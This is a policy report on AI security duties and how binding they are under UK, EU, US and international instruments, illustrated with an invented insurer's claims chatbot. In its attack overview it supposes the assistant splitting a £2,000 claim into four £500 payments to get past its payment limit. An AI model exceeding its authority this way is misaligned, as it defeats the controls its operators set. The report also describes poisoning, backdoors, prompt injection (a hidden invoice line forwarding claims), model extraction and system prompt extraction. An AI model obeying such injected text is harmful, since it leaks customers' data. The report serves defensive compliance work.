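# Security duties for AI systems in the UK, the US and international frameworks: what they cover and how far they bind

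## What AI security covers and who can owe it

AI security is the protection of an AI system's data, model, software and connections against theft, tampering, manipulation and disruption. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) treats it as part of cyber security, and much of the work is ordinary, such as managing access rights, installing patches and keeping backups. The rest is specific to AI, because a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore alter the behaviour, and inspecting the finished model may well not reveal that they did.

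Governments and international bodies now ask companies for this protection through voluntary codes, contract terms, several kinds of law, and treaties. These instruments place the duty on different companies, give it different names and differ in how far they bind. An invented insurer illustrates the differences. It sells motor policies in the UK, the EU and the US, and its website has a chatbot that answers questions about cover, takes claims and pays the small ones. An American laboratory trained the language model, a British software firm built the chatbot on it, and a cloud company runs the servers.

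### What there is to protect

- Training data: the text, images or records from which a model learns. The laboratory gathered most of its data from the public web, and the software firm added several thousand of the insurer's old claims letters.
- Model weights: the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They sit in files like any other data, and whoever copies them can run the model.
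- Prompts and outputs: what customers type and what comes back, but also the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software firm puts ahead of every conversation.
- Connected tools: here the policy database, an email account and the payment system.
- Infrastructure: servers, software libraries, training pipelines and the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model.

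A chatbot that only answers questions can leak information or mislead users. If it is connected to a payment system, a successful manipulation also costs money, so the connected tools matter to an insurer at least as much as the model does.

### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by what the attacker wants to break. Availability attacks stop the system from serving its users. Integrity attacks make it produce what the attacker wants. Privacy attacks extract information, including secrets about the model itself. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy adds a category called misuse, where someone gets round the owner's restrictions on the system. The categories overlap a good deal because one technique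 can serve several of these goals.

In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters examples in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues grant that this is hard in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Systems that keep learning from public input give attackers that control. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Large language models can also be vulnerable because a training set may be little more than a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. This can create a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when someone uses a trigger phrase. Researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning (further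 training for a particular use) and safety training.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input rather than its training. Changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. A claimant could similarly doctor a photograph of a scratched door so that the insurer's damage-assessment model classes the car as a write-off.

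Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The system prompt, the customer's question and the text of an attached invoice all reach it as one run of text, so a sentence in the invoice can work as a command. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, exploits a similar flaw. The attacker may be the user, as with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a document or web page that the system will read, and the user is often the victim. A repair garage could use a hidden line in an invoice to make the claims assistant forward recent claims to an outside address. Researchers have described the same attack on email assistants, including a version in which the malicious message forwards itself to everyone in the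 contact list. Injected text can also cause an AI agent, a system that acts through tools and accounts with little human supervision, to run code or copy out data.

A thief can steal a model by breaking in and copying its weights, or by sending it many queries and working backwards from the answers, a method researchers call model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found extracting an exact copy impossible and extracting even a functional equivalent computationally prohibitive in general. But in 2024 one group used queries alone to recover a layer of commercial language models, along with internal dimensions that the owners had not published. Breaking in looks like the more realistic way to steal the whole of a large model.

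Attackers can extract training data that a model has memorised, and larger models are more prone to memorising it. An attacker who supplies the opening of a passage can sometimes get the rest, and the more the attacker already knows, the more they can extract. Researchers have obtained fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying a single sentence. Membership inference establishes only whether a given record was in the training set, but that is enough to reveal a diagnosis if the set came from patients with a rare disease. Attackers can also target system prompts, and in some tests a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of them.

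Few of these attacks have a proven defence. The notable exception is differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn about any one record, but it offers no guarantee against model extraction. Most other defences are empirical, meaning that they hold until somebody finds a way round them. One theoretical result is that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A legal duty to make a chatbot immune to prompt injection would therefore be impossible to meet at present, but a company can meet a duty to take precautions, test its systems and limit damage. In its code, the UK government accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after a company has applied its controls.

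### Securing AI, defending with AI, resisting AI

Official documents on AI and cyber security often fail to distinguish between three tasks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) names them separately as Secure, Defend and Thwart. It is a preliminary draft that NIST took to a workshop in January 2026.

Secure means managing the cyber security problems that arise when an organisation brings AI into its own systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* cites two of the draft's examples, power grids that use AI to balance loads and customer service desks that use it for first contact. The insurer's chatbot also falls under Secure. The category is broad because the draft's definition of AI systems, as the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq summarise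 it, includes applications, infrastructure and whole organisations that incorporate AI. Defend means using AI for protection, for example a model that searches the insurer's network logs for signs of a break-in. Thwart means building resilience against attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails to the claims department.

The three overlap. A log-sifting model is itself an AI system that somebody has to secure, and Cuthill said in the NIST news release on the draft that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three. But an organisation can owe a legal duty in one area and not another. An insurer that ran no AI could owe a duty to prepare for AI-written phishing, while a duty to protect model weights would not apply to it. From here on, this report covers Secure, the protection of AI systems themselves.

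### Where security ends and safety begins

AI safety concerns harm from an AI system whether or not anyone attacked it, while security presupposes an adversary. If the chatbot quotes the wrong excess, the insurer has a safety or quality problem when the cause is an inaccurate model, and a security problem when the cause is false policy terms that somebody planted in its database. Vassilev and colleagues set a similar scope, leaving out failures that arise without an adversary. They also warn that resistance to attack is neither a complete solution to safety nor a subset of it. Two cases are harder to classify.

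Suppose a thief logs in with a stolen password and copies a laboratory's model weights. The NIST taxonomy does not cover this theft, because it includes extraction by query but leaves ordinary break-ins to traditional cyber security. That boundary belongs to a research field, and lawmakers need not follow it. The UK government asks developers to put proportionate protections around confidential weights, however a thief might get in. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and can study it closely to design attacks that also work on other models. The laboratory can no longer monitor how people use that copy or ban an account. The worst consequences of this security failure may therefore be safety ones. But if duties are classified by cause, the duty to guard the weights is still a security duty, whatever the thief might do with them.

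The agent's case is harder to classify. Suppose the claims assistant has authority to pay up to £500, receives a valid claim for £2,000, and makes four payments of £500. Its instructions did not rule out splitting the payment. Nobody attacked it, so this is a safety failure, and on a strict definition it is not also a security failure.

The insurer's staff see four odd payments in a log and cannot tell at first whether the assistant misjudged its task or hidden text in an invoice steered it. The precaution is the same in both cases. Under the UK code, developers and system operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and a payment system that limits the total paid per claim stops the overpayment whatever caused it. Under the code, systems should also withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as attacks, so it covers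 some safety failures too. If an agent enters another company's network without permission, that company has had a break-in by any normal standard, even though no human intended one. Overreach without an attacker is best read as a safety failure that some security duties happen to cover, chiefly those on permissions and logging. Whether a particular law covers it depends on that law's wording.

### Who is who

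The rulebooks do not all use the same terms for those who owe security duties. The UK code names developers, system operators and data custodians. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard that grew out of the code, keeps those names and links two of them to the EU AI Act: developers "can be" providers, and system operators "can be" deployers. "Can be" is the right wording because the roles do not always match. A company that adapts a model is a developer under the code even if it never sells anything, whereas a provider under the Act puts a system or model on the market, or into service, under its own name. ETSI gives no equivalent in the Act for data custodians.

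| Term | Where it applies | Who it means | In the insurer's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | UK code, ETSI standard | Creates or adapts an AI model or system | The laboratory and the software firm |
| System operator | UK code, ETSI standard | Deploys AI in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract | The insurer, and the software firm if it installs the chatbot |
| Data custodian | UK code, ETSI standard | Controls permissions for the data and its integrity | The insurer for claims files, the laboratory for its own training data |
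| Provider | EU AI Act | Develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name | The laboratory for the model, the software firm for the chatbot |
| Deployer | EU AI Act | Uses an AI system in its own operations or services | The insurer |
| Manufacturer | EU product law | Makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name | The software firm, if it sells the chatbot as a software product |
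| Frontier developer | US state laws | Trains models above a set amount of computing power | The laboratory, if its training run was large enough |

Most of these names describe what a company does with an AI system, but "frontier developer" depends on the size of a training run. The insurer would not become one by deploying chatbots, even in every US state.

One company can hold more than one role. The software firm is a developer because it adapted the laboratory's model, and it is also a system operator if its contract has it install the chatbot in the insurer's systems. The insurer starts as a system operator and data custodian. If its analysts later fine-tune the model on this year's claims, that adaptation makes the insurer a developer too. It may also become a provider under the AI Act, depending on the kind of system and the kind of change.

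The UK code is not quite consistent about organisations that build AI for their own use. Its definitions make an organisation that creates a model and deploys it internally both a developer and a system operator, but its table of common cases lists an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a developer only. Such an organisation would do better to follow the definitions, because several of the code's requirements, such as logging what the system and its users do, apply only to system operators.

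Some companies in the chain have no role under the UK code, or only an indirect one. A reseller that offers models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the code. The code also has no separate role for the cloud company that runs the insurer's servers, but the UK government recommends that developers and system operators make sure their contracts with cloud services support compliance. This voluntary recommendation can therefore lead to contract terms that customers can enforce against the cloud company.

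## What makes a security duty binding

A security duty can be worded as a command and have no legal force. The UK government's voluntary AI code sets out what developers "shall" do, but developers break no law by ignoring it. A contract clause requiring "reasonable" security sounds much milder, yet the customer can sue if the supplier breaches it. A test of whether a duty binds therefore cannot rely on how strongly the duty is worded.

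International relations scholars needed a test of how binding a document is before AI lawyers did, because states sign many documents that fall between a law and a statement of good intentions. The test they use most comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which breaks legal force down into obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can have a lot of one and little of another.

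### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation means that a rule legally binds someone, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is near the top of the scale because it states without qualification that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place. At the bottom are explicitly non-binding texts, such as the 1992 principles on forests, which have "Non-Legally Binding" in their title. A binding treaty can still require very little of its parties, as when members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which UN conferences have issued declarations in unconditional language although they had no agreed power to make law. Many AI documents are closer to this second case.

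A rule is precise when it leaves little room for reasonable interpretation. A speed limit is precise, while a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reckless. Similarly, a duty to encrypt model weights would be more precise than a duty to give them "proportionate" protection. A precise rule is not always stricter than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign that tells them to drive slowly than for a limit of 55. Drafters can also use precise language to create exceptions and loopholes.

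Delegation means that the parties have given a third party authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it or add to it. The strongest form is a court that makes binding decisions and hears private claimants. Arbitration and mediation are weaker, and at the lowest level the parties only bargain with each other.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Sherman Act, the founding US antitrust statute, is so vague that judges have had to work out what "restraint of trade" means. Abbott and colleagues rank this combination of loose wording and strong courts almost level with full legalisation. They give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, though they warn against treating the resulting ranking as strict. *The Concept of International Delegation* points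 out that more precision can mean less delegation, presumably because an exact text leaves a court less to decide. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the US pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid a broad grant of authority. The insurer may well worry more about a vague duty with an active regulator behind it than about an exact one that nobody enforces.

### What legal form leaves out

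Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that researchers could use it to test whether legalisation improves compliance. They also left out how strict a rule is, because a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to “Legalization”*, object that the definition is too narrow. They see law as part of a society's practices, beliefs and traditions, and think its role in politics depends on its legitimacy, its fit with custom and who took part in making it. If they are right, formal status alone will predict behaviour poorly. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, report a similar view among scholars who study law in action. Some of these scholars call the line between binding "hard" law and non-binding "soft" law illusory because even domestic statutes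 vary so much in their effect.

Shaffer and Pollack also use the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. A laboratory that already guarded its model weights well would comply with a new law requiring it to do so, but the law would not have changed its conduct. A voluntary code that led a careless laboratory to start guarding its weights would be effective without binding anyone.

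Voluntary codes can also fail to change policy. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* covers four high-income countries four years after the World Health Organization adopted its code. Most informants reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result, much as they had at eleven months. This is weak evidence about AI security because it concerns one health policy code and relies on interviews, but the proposed explanation also applies to AI security. Such international agreements seem to work when they suit the participants' interests, when some institution promotes compliance or penalises departures, and when well-funded groups push for them. Of these three conditions, only the second has much to do with an agreement's legal form.

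Binding force also changes over time. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention, and two years later states added the much more exact Montreal Protocol. Non-binding texts can prepare the way for binding ones or fill in their detail afterwards. The UK code has grown into a European standard, although that standard is also voluntary. But Shaffer and Pollack show that states sometimes promote soft law to undermine a binding rule they dislike, as happened in the dispute between the US and the EU over genetically modified food.

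They add in a footnote that a non-binding text can influence how a judge reads a binding one. If a customer sued the insurer over leaked claims files and the case depended on whether its security was "appropriate", a lawyer might well cite the UK code as a guide to what careful companies do, though the code would still not be law.

Shaffer and Pollack think both sides of the debate over whether law can be binding by degrees have a point. Negotiators can choose how binding to make an agreement, but a judge has to decide whether the finished text binds or not. A company that deploys AI usually encounters these instruments after they are finished, so it makes sense to treat legal status as a yes-or-no question and to speak of degrees only for wording and enforcement.

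### Five questions to ask of any instrument

Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about states, which know which treaties they have joined. A company first has to work out whether it belongs to the class of parties that a law covers, and then whether the law has started to apply. Adding these two points to the original three gives five questions:

1. Is it law? Statutes and regulations are, and guidance is not. A contract is not legislation, but between the parties it has the same practical effect, since a court will enforce it.
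2. Whom does it bind? The answer may be a role, such as manufacturer, or a size threshold, or one named supplier.
3. How exact is the requirement? This decides how confidently a company can tell that it has complied.
4. Who enforces it? It may be a regulator, a court, a customer or nobody.
5. Does it apply yet?

A duty is binding if a court, regulator or contract partner can enforce it against a named class of parties from a known date. A vaguely worded duty can still meet this definition.

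### How a duty comes to bind

The answers depend a good deal on the route by which a requirement acquires its force. Seven routes matter for AI security.

- Directly applicable statute. An Act of Parliament or an EU regulation binds companies without further legislation on the duty itself. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, is a regulation of this kind. Member states still have to supply the enforcement. Mondaq's *Malta Implements National Framework For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes how Malta published rules in September 2026 that named its Digital Innovation Authority as the body that investigates products and imposes penalties.
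- Directive needing national law. An EU directive is addressed to member states, which have to write its requirements into their own law. A company's duties are then in the national statute, so they can differ between countries and can arrive late in some of them.
- Power to make regulations. Parliament passes an Act that lets ministers or regulators impose duties later. Under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulators could designate "critical suppliers", but Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) notes that the suppliers' actual duties would come in regulations.
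- Standard backed by statute. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. No one has to use it, but the law presumes that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirement it covers, unless someone shows otherwise.
- Contract. Two parties can turn any document into a duty by agreeing to follow it. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment, for example, become legally binding when the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. Customers can also pass their own legal duties down to suppliers this way. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* predicts that firms outside the UK Bill will feel its effects through customers, procurement and insurers.
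- Enforcement of a company's own public statements. Consumer law commonly forbids businesses to mislead their customers, so a false claim about security can be unlawful even where no law required the security.
- Ratified treaty. A treaty normally binds a state after signature, ratification (the state's formal consent) and entry into force. Some treaties then take effect directly in national courts, and others need domestic legislation before a company owes anything.

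Harmonised standards are voluntary, but their absence can change what a manufacturer must do. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (2026) explains that the makers of some products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" may assess their own compliance if they have applied a harmonised standard or one of two recognised alternatives. Where none of these exists, they must pay for an outside assessment. The standards are not ready yet.

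### Six hard cases

The UK's code is voluntary, and no one can enforce it. It names the parties it is meant for and goes into some detail, and companies can already follow it. The word "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. Like the UN declarations, the code is firmly worded but comes from a body that was not making law.

An EU duty becomes law when its legislation enters into force, but if it has a later start date, it may require nothing for years. Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act start on different dates, so it is better to check the date for each duty than for the Act as a whole. The Act's rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. If the software firm sells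 the insurer's chatbot as a product in the EU, it may already have to report such vulnerabilities and incidents, even though the Act does not yet regulate the chatbot's design.

The UK clause on AI is harder to classify. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it find out how AI security incidents happen, with regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. But Miller, writing from an AI security firm, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak because it lets the government gather information only after an incident has resulted from a "loss of oversight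 or control" of an AI agent.

Either way, the clause gives ministers a power and does not itself tell a company how to secure anything. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on whom Abbott and colleagues draw, separated rules that require people to act or refrain from acting from rules that confer powers to make, change or apply such rules. Baroness Kidron made the practical complaint in a debate on another bill, saying that the government's amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection" (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*). Once the clause is law, a company could receive a demand under it, but until ministers use the power, there may be no requirement that the insurer can compare with anything else.

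A treaty that a state has signed but not ratified does not yet bind that state to its terms, though international law does expect the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A company such as an insurer owes nothing under the treaty. Ratification might not change that, because the state might still have to pass a law, and it could choose how much of the burden to put on companies.

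NIST guidelines do not bind private companies by themselves, but a contract can make them binding. If an insurer's contract requires its software supplier to follow one, the supplier has a duty from the date set in the contract, and the insurer can enforce it. The wording may weaken that duty, because guidelines are often written as recommendations, and a supplier told to "consider" a control has probably complied once it has considered it. The supplier also owes the duty only to the insurer, so a policyholder whose claims file leaks will not usually be able to sue for a breach of it.

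The last case is a laboratory that promises on its website to keep its model weights under strict protection. The promise is not law, but if the protection does not exist, a consumer regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive. Nobody can be sure that such a pledge is enforceable until a regulator tries to enforce one. The regulator would be enforcing the general duty not to mislead, so the laboratory could comply by taking the promise down. A vague pledge is also safer to make than an exact one, because a regulator would find it harder to prove false.

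The insurer's compliance officer could ask the same questions about every group of instruments the company might encounter, and fill in a table one group at a time. The following sections are organized the same way.

| | UK code and European standard | US guidance and contracts | EU law | US state laws | General cyber security and data protection law | Treaties, declarations and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
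| Is it law? | | | | | | |
| Whom does it bind? | | | | | | |
| How exact is the requirement? | | | | | | |
| Who enforces it? | | | | | | |
| Does it apply yet? | | | | | | |

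## The UK's voluntary code and the European standard made from it

The UK's AI code began as advice from cyber security agencies. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, recommendations for companies that provide AI systems, such as the software firm in the insurer's chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) lists the four stages they cover: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. According to the NCSC, agencies from 17 countries besides the UK endorsed the guidelines. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* names Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea among those countries.

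### From guidelines to European Standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the Guidelines into a draft code and asked for comments on it between May and August 2024. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out the government's plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard.

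DSIT's case for acting rested partly on a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it. About 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. A separate risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few had happened outside research. In 2024, DSIT therefore had better evidence that companies were neglecting AI security than that this neglect had done them much harm.

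The consultation drew 123 responses. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) reports that, of the 116 respondents who answered the question on the plan for a code and a standard, 80% agreed with it, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Because the question covered both together, the results don't show how many would have supported only one. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. Only 32 respondents gave reasons for their answer, so the size of each group is unknown.

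DSIT cited the support for its plan as a reason not to legislate yet. It also wrote that "a majority" found the draft detailed enough, but the figure was 45%, with 32% disagreeing. It kept the code short anyway and commissioned a separate implementation guide. It had also left open the option of regulating later, a step it had already taken with its earlier code for connected consumer devices.

The UK government published the finished code on 31 January 2025. ETSI issued a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April, and then put the text to the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. It published the resulting European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of their wording, including a mention of "the voluntary Code" in the definition of end-users.

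In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanies the UK code, the government promised to update the code to mirror the standard. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that this would happen soon, but on 19 May 2026 the page still showed no update since the day of publication. The delay makes little practical difference because the texts are so close. One difference could matter for a firm that only maintains a chatbot for someone else. ETSI's definition of a system operator, unlike the UK's, expressly includes ongoing maintenance.

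### What falls outside

The code and the standard apply to all kinds of AI, with no threshold for size or risk, so the same 13 principles cover an insurer's fraud filter and an AI lab's largest model. The main exclusion is for academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and will never deploy them. Open-source models are in scope, although some of the provisions for developers fit them less well.

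The code also leaves out ethics, bias and safety. Several respondents wanted requirements on these subjects, but DSIT declined because the code deals only with security. The code doesn't cover all of a company's security either. DSIT treats it as an addendum to its code for software vendors, and in *Cyber security codes of practice* it asks organisations to implement every applicable code as a minimum. The software firm could meet all 13 AI principles and still fall short of what the government expects of its ordinary software.

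### The 13 principles

The principles follow an AI system through five phases:

- Secure design (principles 1 to 4): companies train their staff in AI threats, weigh the security risks before deciding to build a system, analyse the attacks it could face, and make it possible for people to oversee it.
- Secure development (5 to 9): they keep track of data, models and prompts, control access to their infrastructure, vet suppliers and components, document where training data came from, and test before release.
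- Secure deployment (10): system operators tell users where their data goes and how the system can fail, and should help them during and after an incident.
- Secure maintenance (11 and 12): developers supply security updates, system operators pass them on and keep logs, and both should watch for changes in the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life (13): companies dispose of data and models safely when they hand a system over or shut it down.

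The four principles in the table show how the work is divided between the three roles. "Should" marks a recommendation, and everything else in the table is a requirement of the code.

| Principle | Developers | System operators | Data custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Threat assessment | Analyse threats and manage risks, including those from functions the system does not need. Tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve. | Analyse threats and apply controls, taking account of cost. Pass unresolved threats on to users. Should obtain assurance from outside parties that handle some of the risk. | No task |
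| 5. Asset protection | Keep an inventory of assets, track versions, and check and clean data. Give confidential training data and model weights proportionate protection. | Do the same inventory, tracking and checking. Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Should be able to restore a known good state. | Do the same inventory, tracking and checking. Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. |
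| 7. Supply chain | Follow secure software supply chain processes. Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. | Do the same. Justify in writing any poorly documented or poorly secured component, and share the document with users. Tell users before updating a model. | No task, although the principle names them |
| 13. End of life | Involve data custodians when transferring or retiring a model or its data, and dispose of it securely. | The same as developers | Take part in the transfer or disposal |

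Principle 3 requires warnings to be passed along the whole supply chain. The laboratory cannot make its model immune to prompt injection, so it tells the software firm, which tells the insurer. The insurer must then tell its own users, who include consumers under the code. Read literally, the principle means that a motorist asking about windscreen cover should be told that hidden text in an attachment can manipulate the chatbot. Few motorists will act on that information, but the software firm's warning to the insurer is probably more useful, because the insurer can respond by limiting what the chatbot may pay out.

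Data custodians get less attention than the list of roles suggests. They have no task under principle 3, and no provision under principle 7 mentions them. Their most important task, under principle 2, is to make sure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data it was trained on. As custodian of its claims letters, the insurer therefore has to decide whether a model trained on them should be used in a public chatbot.

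DSIT softened the supply chain principle after the consultation. The draft required developers and system operators to hold AI suppliers to the same security requirements as suppliers of other software components. Under the final code, they follow "secure software supply chain processes". A related provision under principle 2 requires them to carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but only recommends that they ensure the provider follows the code. An insurer could find that a software provider ignores half the principles, sign the contract anyway and still claim to follow the code, provided it had assessed the risks and could justify its choice in writing.

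DSIT added Principle 13 after respondents to the draft code asked for something on the end of a system's life. Its wording is looser than the rest of the code. A company that shares ownership of a model has to dispose of it securely, which makes little sense if the company plans to keep using it. Presumably the provision concerns leftover copies. A company that retires a system has to delete "applicable data and configuration details", but the text does not mention model weights. That is a gap for the insurer, because a model fine-tuned on claims letters may have memorised parts of them. It would be sensible to delete the fine-tuned weights as well.

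### How "shall" works in a text nobody must follow

DSIT explains in a footnote that a company that wants to follow the code is expected to meet at least every "shall" provision. ETSI also uses "shall" and "should", and bans "must" from its standards except in direct quotations.

Respondents cared about the difference between requirements and recommendations, and DSIT changed several provisions from one to the other. Developers now "shall" release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let customers check that a model file is genuine, whereas the draft only recommended documenting them. DSIT also changed the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation.

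Requirements worded with "shall" can still be hard to apply. Developers and system operators have to ensure that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, which can only mean reasonable resistance, since no current language model is immune to prompt injection. Other provisions let the company decide how much protection is enough. A system operator, for example, chooses its controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The most exact wording is often in the recommendations, such as the one that developers should record the web address of each scraped page and the date and time they obtained it.

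Some respondents asked for a certification scheme, and ETSI has worked on TS 104 216, a companion document for assessing conformity. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026. Without an outside assessment, a company's claim to follow the code or the standard is only its own statement. If the insurer writes either document into its contract with the software firm, its lawyers will need to name the document and version and say whether the "should" provisions are binding.

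### A European Standard that is not a harmonised standard

The software firm would be mistaken to tell the insurer that meeting EN 304 223 makes its chatbot compliant with the EU AI Act. The mistake is easy to make because ETSI's publicity piece *A world first* (2026) says that the upgrade to a European Standard brings "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act".

The term "European Standard" describes how a text was approved. One of three recognised standards bodies adopts the text, then national bodies adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do both for EN 304 223. Estonia's standards body listed the ETSI text as a national standard from 31 December 2025, and its catalogue lists no related directives or regulations for it.

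A harmonised standard also needs a request from the European Commission and a reference in the EU's Official Journal before it gives a presumption of conformity. For AI systems, the Commission's *General FAQ* shows that the request for cybersecurity specifications went to CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised standards bodies. EN 304 223 came from the UK code instead, and it lists the AI Act only among background references, which are not needed to conform to the standard.

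CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 in response. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, it is meant to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which covers the cyber security of high-risk systems. It went out to national bodies for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The Commission will then review it before deciding whether to put it forward for the Official Journal. Although prEN 18282 is intended to become a harmonised standard, the draft carries a warning that nobody may yet call it a European Standard. EN 304 223 is already a European Standard but is not currently harmonised.

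EN 304 223 covers the whole organisation, including staff training and dealings with users, while the CEN-CENELEC draft concentrates on attacks specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. For data poisoning, for instance, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and limit an attack, and then covers testing and acceptance criteria. A provider that follows EN 304 223 now will probably have done some of the groundwork for the CEN-CENELEC standard, such as threat analysis and records, but that work is unlikely to be enough.

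### Later guidance from the cyber agencies

Since the code appeared, national cyber agencies have published joint guidance on narrower subjects. In May 2025, agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand issued advice on AI data security. It adds detail on keeping data trustworthy, such as by digitally signing datasets and tracking their origins. In December 2025, agencies from those four countries, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands published principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls factories, power grids and water plants. Failures in this equipment can injure people, so the agencies put more weight on human oversight and on systems that fail safely. Insurers would have little use for these principles, except perhaps when underwriting a factory.

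The guidance on AI agents matters more to it. Six agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published the guidance on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cyber security guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those countries. According to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the guidance covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on the agent. It would therefore cover the claims assistant that split a £2,000 payment into four, even though nobody attacked the assistant.

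According to A&O Shearman's summary, the agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. The insurer, for example, could let its assistant answer questions about cover for some months before connecting it to the payment system. This guidance is also voluntary, but it addresses how gradually a company should extend an AI system's permissions, on which neither the UK code nor EN 304 223 has a provision.

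## US federal guidance and how contracts make it compulsory

No US federal statute specifies how private companies in general must secure their AI systems. State laws cover the largest developers and consumer protection law covers false claims, but most federal text on AI security is advice from NIST. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency, so it can write standards but cannot fine a company for ignoring them. The advice becomes compulsory for federal agencies when Congress or the White House requires them to follow it, and for the agencies' suppliers when their contracts require it.

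### What NIST has published

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | AI risks of every kind | Final, January 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cyber security of AI, and AI in cyber security | Initial preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays for AI systems | Security controls for particular uses of AI | Discussion drafts, with no overlay issued by the end of May 2026 |
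| SP 800-239 | AI data centres | Initial public draft, open for comment until 25 September 2026 |
| Key practices for incident readiness and response | AI agents that exceed their instructions in training or testing | Published 16 October 2026 |

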